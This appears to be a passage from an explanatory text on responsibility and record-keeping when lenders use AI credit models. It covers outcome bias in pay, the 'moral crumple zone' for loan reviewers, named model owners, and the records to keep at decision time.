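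An AI system isn't paid, so deferred pay can affect its decisions only through the people responsible for it. An executive with £468,000 at stake may insist on a live trial or read the three-month default figures. But deferred pay can also introduce outcome bias, where managers are judged by results rather than by the quality of their decisions. If the bank cuts bonuses whenever defaults rise, it will punish careful managers in a recession and reward careless ones in a boom, because defaults also depend on the economy.

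### Blaming the nearest person

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can become a *moral crumple zone*. Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver, the operator can take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France flight 447.

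A loan reviewer could easily be held responsible for decisions over which she has limited control. Suppose she has to confirm 160 of a model's approvals in an eight-hour day, which gives her three minutes for each. She can stop a loan, but she can't change the model, the approval cut-off or the number of files she has to review. When one of the loans defaults, the log shows that she approved it.

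If the lender blames a reviewer when a loan defaults, she will learn to refuse borderline applicants. An applicant with a 7% default risk is worth about $70 to the lender on average, but the reviewer could lose her job over a default. In their roulette experiment, Baron and Hershey found that people rated the safe choice lower when they learned that the bet would have won. Lenders rarely learn whether the people they refuse would have repaid, so almost all the blame falls on approvals.

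The usual reply is that someone still has to be responsible for the result, because otherwise nobody has a reason to act on a warning. The PRA, for example, expects large banks to make a named senior manager responsible for model risk. This fits Elish's argument if the named person has real control. The reviewer should be responsible for what she could check in three minutes, such as an income that didn't match the payslip, and the executive who set the cut-off and allowed three minutes a file should be responsible for the rest.

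The owner of an AI system needs the authority to suspend it and enough time to understand it. Shabad warns that people who are only nominally responsible can describe what a system did but can't answer for it. When the owner changes jobs, the successor should sign for the loans that are still outstanding. The first owner remains answerable for the original decision to delegate, and the successor is answerable for acting on warnings that arrive after the handover.

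### What to record when the decision is made

A fair review years later depends on what the lender wrote down at the time. A record for the loan at the start of this section might contain the following:

| Item | Example | Use in a later review |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Income of $40,000, with a copy of the payslip | To find out whether the system misread anything |
| System version | Model 4.2, with its cut-off and settings | To rerun the model and find other loans it approved |
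| Forecast | 5% default within 12 months, 12% within 48 | To compare with the results of similar loans |
| Alternatives | Lend $15,000 instead of $20,000, or refuse | To see what else the lender could have done |
| Overrides | None, or the change, the person and the reason | To separate staff's judgement from the model's |
| Review dates | 12 and 48 months, with a named team | To make sure someone looks even if nothing goes wrong |

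The forecast is especially important because people misremember their own predictions, so nobody should be able to edit it afterwards. The reasons matter too, since a fact can seem much more important once the result is known. For corporate loans, Legal 500 recommends a credit memorandum that explains why the deal makes sense, which risks matter and how the lender will limit them. Staff who later handle a default may give little weight to a memorandum that reads like a machine's summary of the borrower's data.

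A lender that uses a language-model agent should keep fuller records, including the agent's instructions, the documents it read and each action it took, because the vendor may have withdrawn the model by the time anyone wants to rerun it. The agent's written reasons may be unreliable, so the lender should also keep the results of any repeated tests on the same application.

The lender has to keep these records at least until the last review date, well past the AI Act's six-month minimum for logs. A liability insurer may need its records for more than ten years, while a clothing retailer might need them for only a season or two. Privacy law may require a lender to delete refused applicants' details sooner. The lender could then complete a blind review of a sample before deleting them and keep only the findings.

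Shabad objects that a complete audit trail can contain every input and output without showing who understood what was happening or who accepted responsibility. This is true of the logs that software generates automatically, but a company assigns responsibility before anything goes wrong and can also document that. One signed page could record who chose to use the system, for which loans and up to what volume, what evidence they relied on, and who could suspend it.

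A reviewer can look for evidence beyond a signature that the owner understood the system. The owner may have asked the developer questions before signing, or refused to let the system handle a type of loan that was new to it. The reviewer can also check what the owner did when the first vintage had 120 defaults at three months instead of the expected 100. An owner who never opened the three-month report is partly responsible for what followed.
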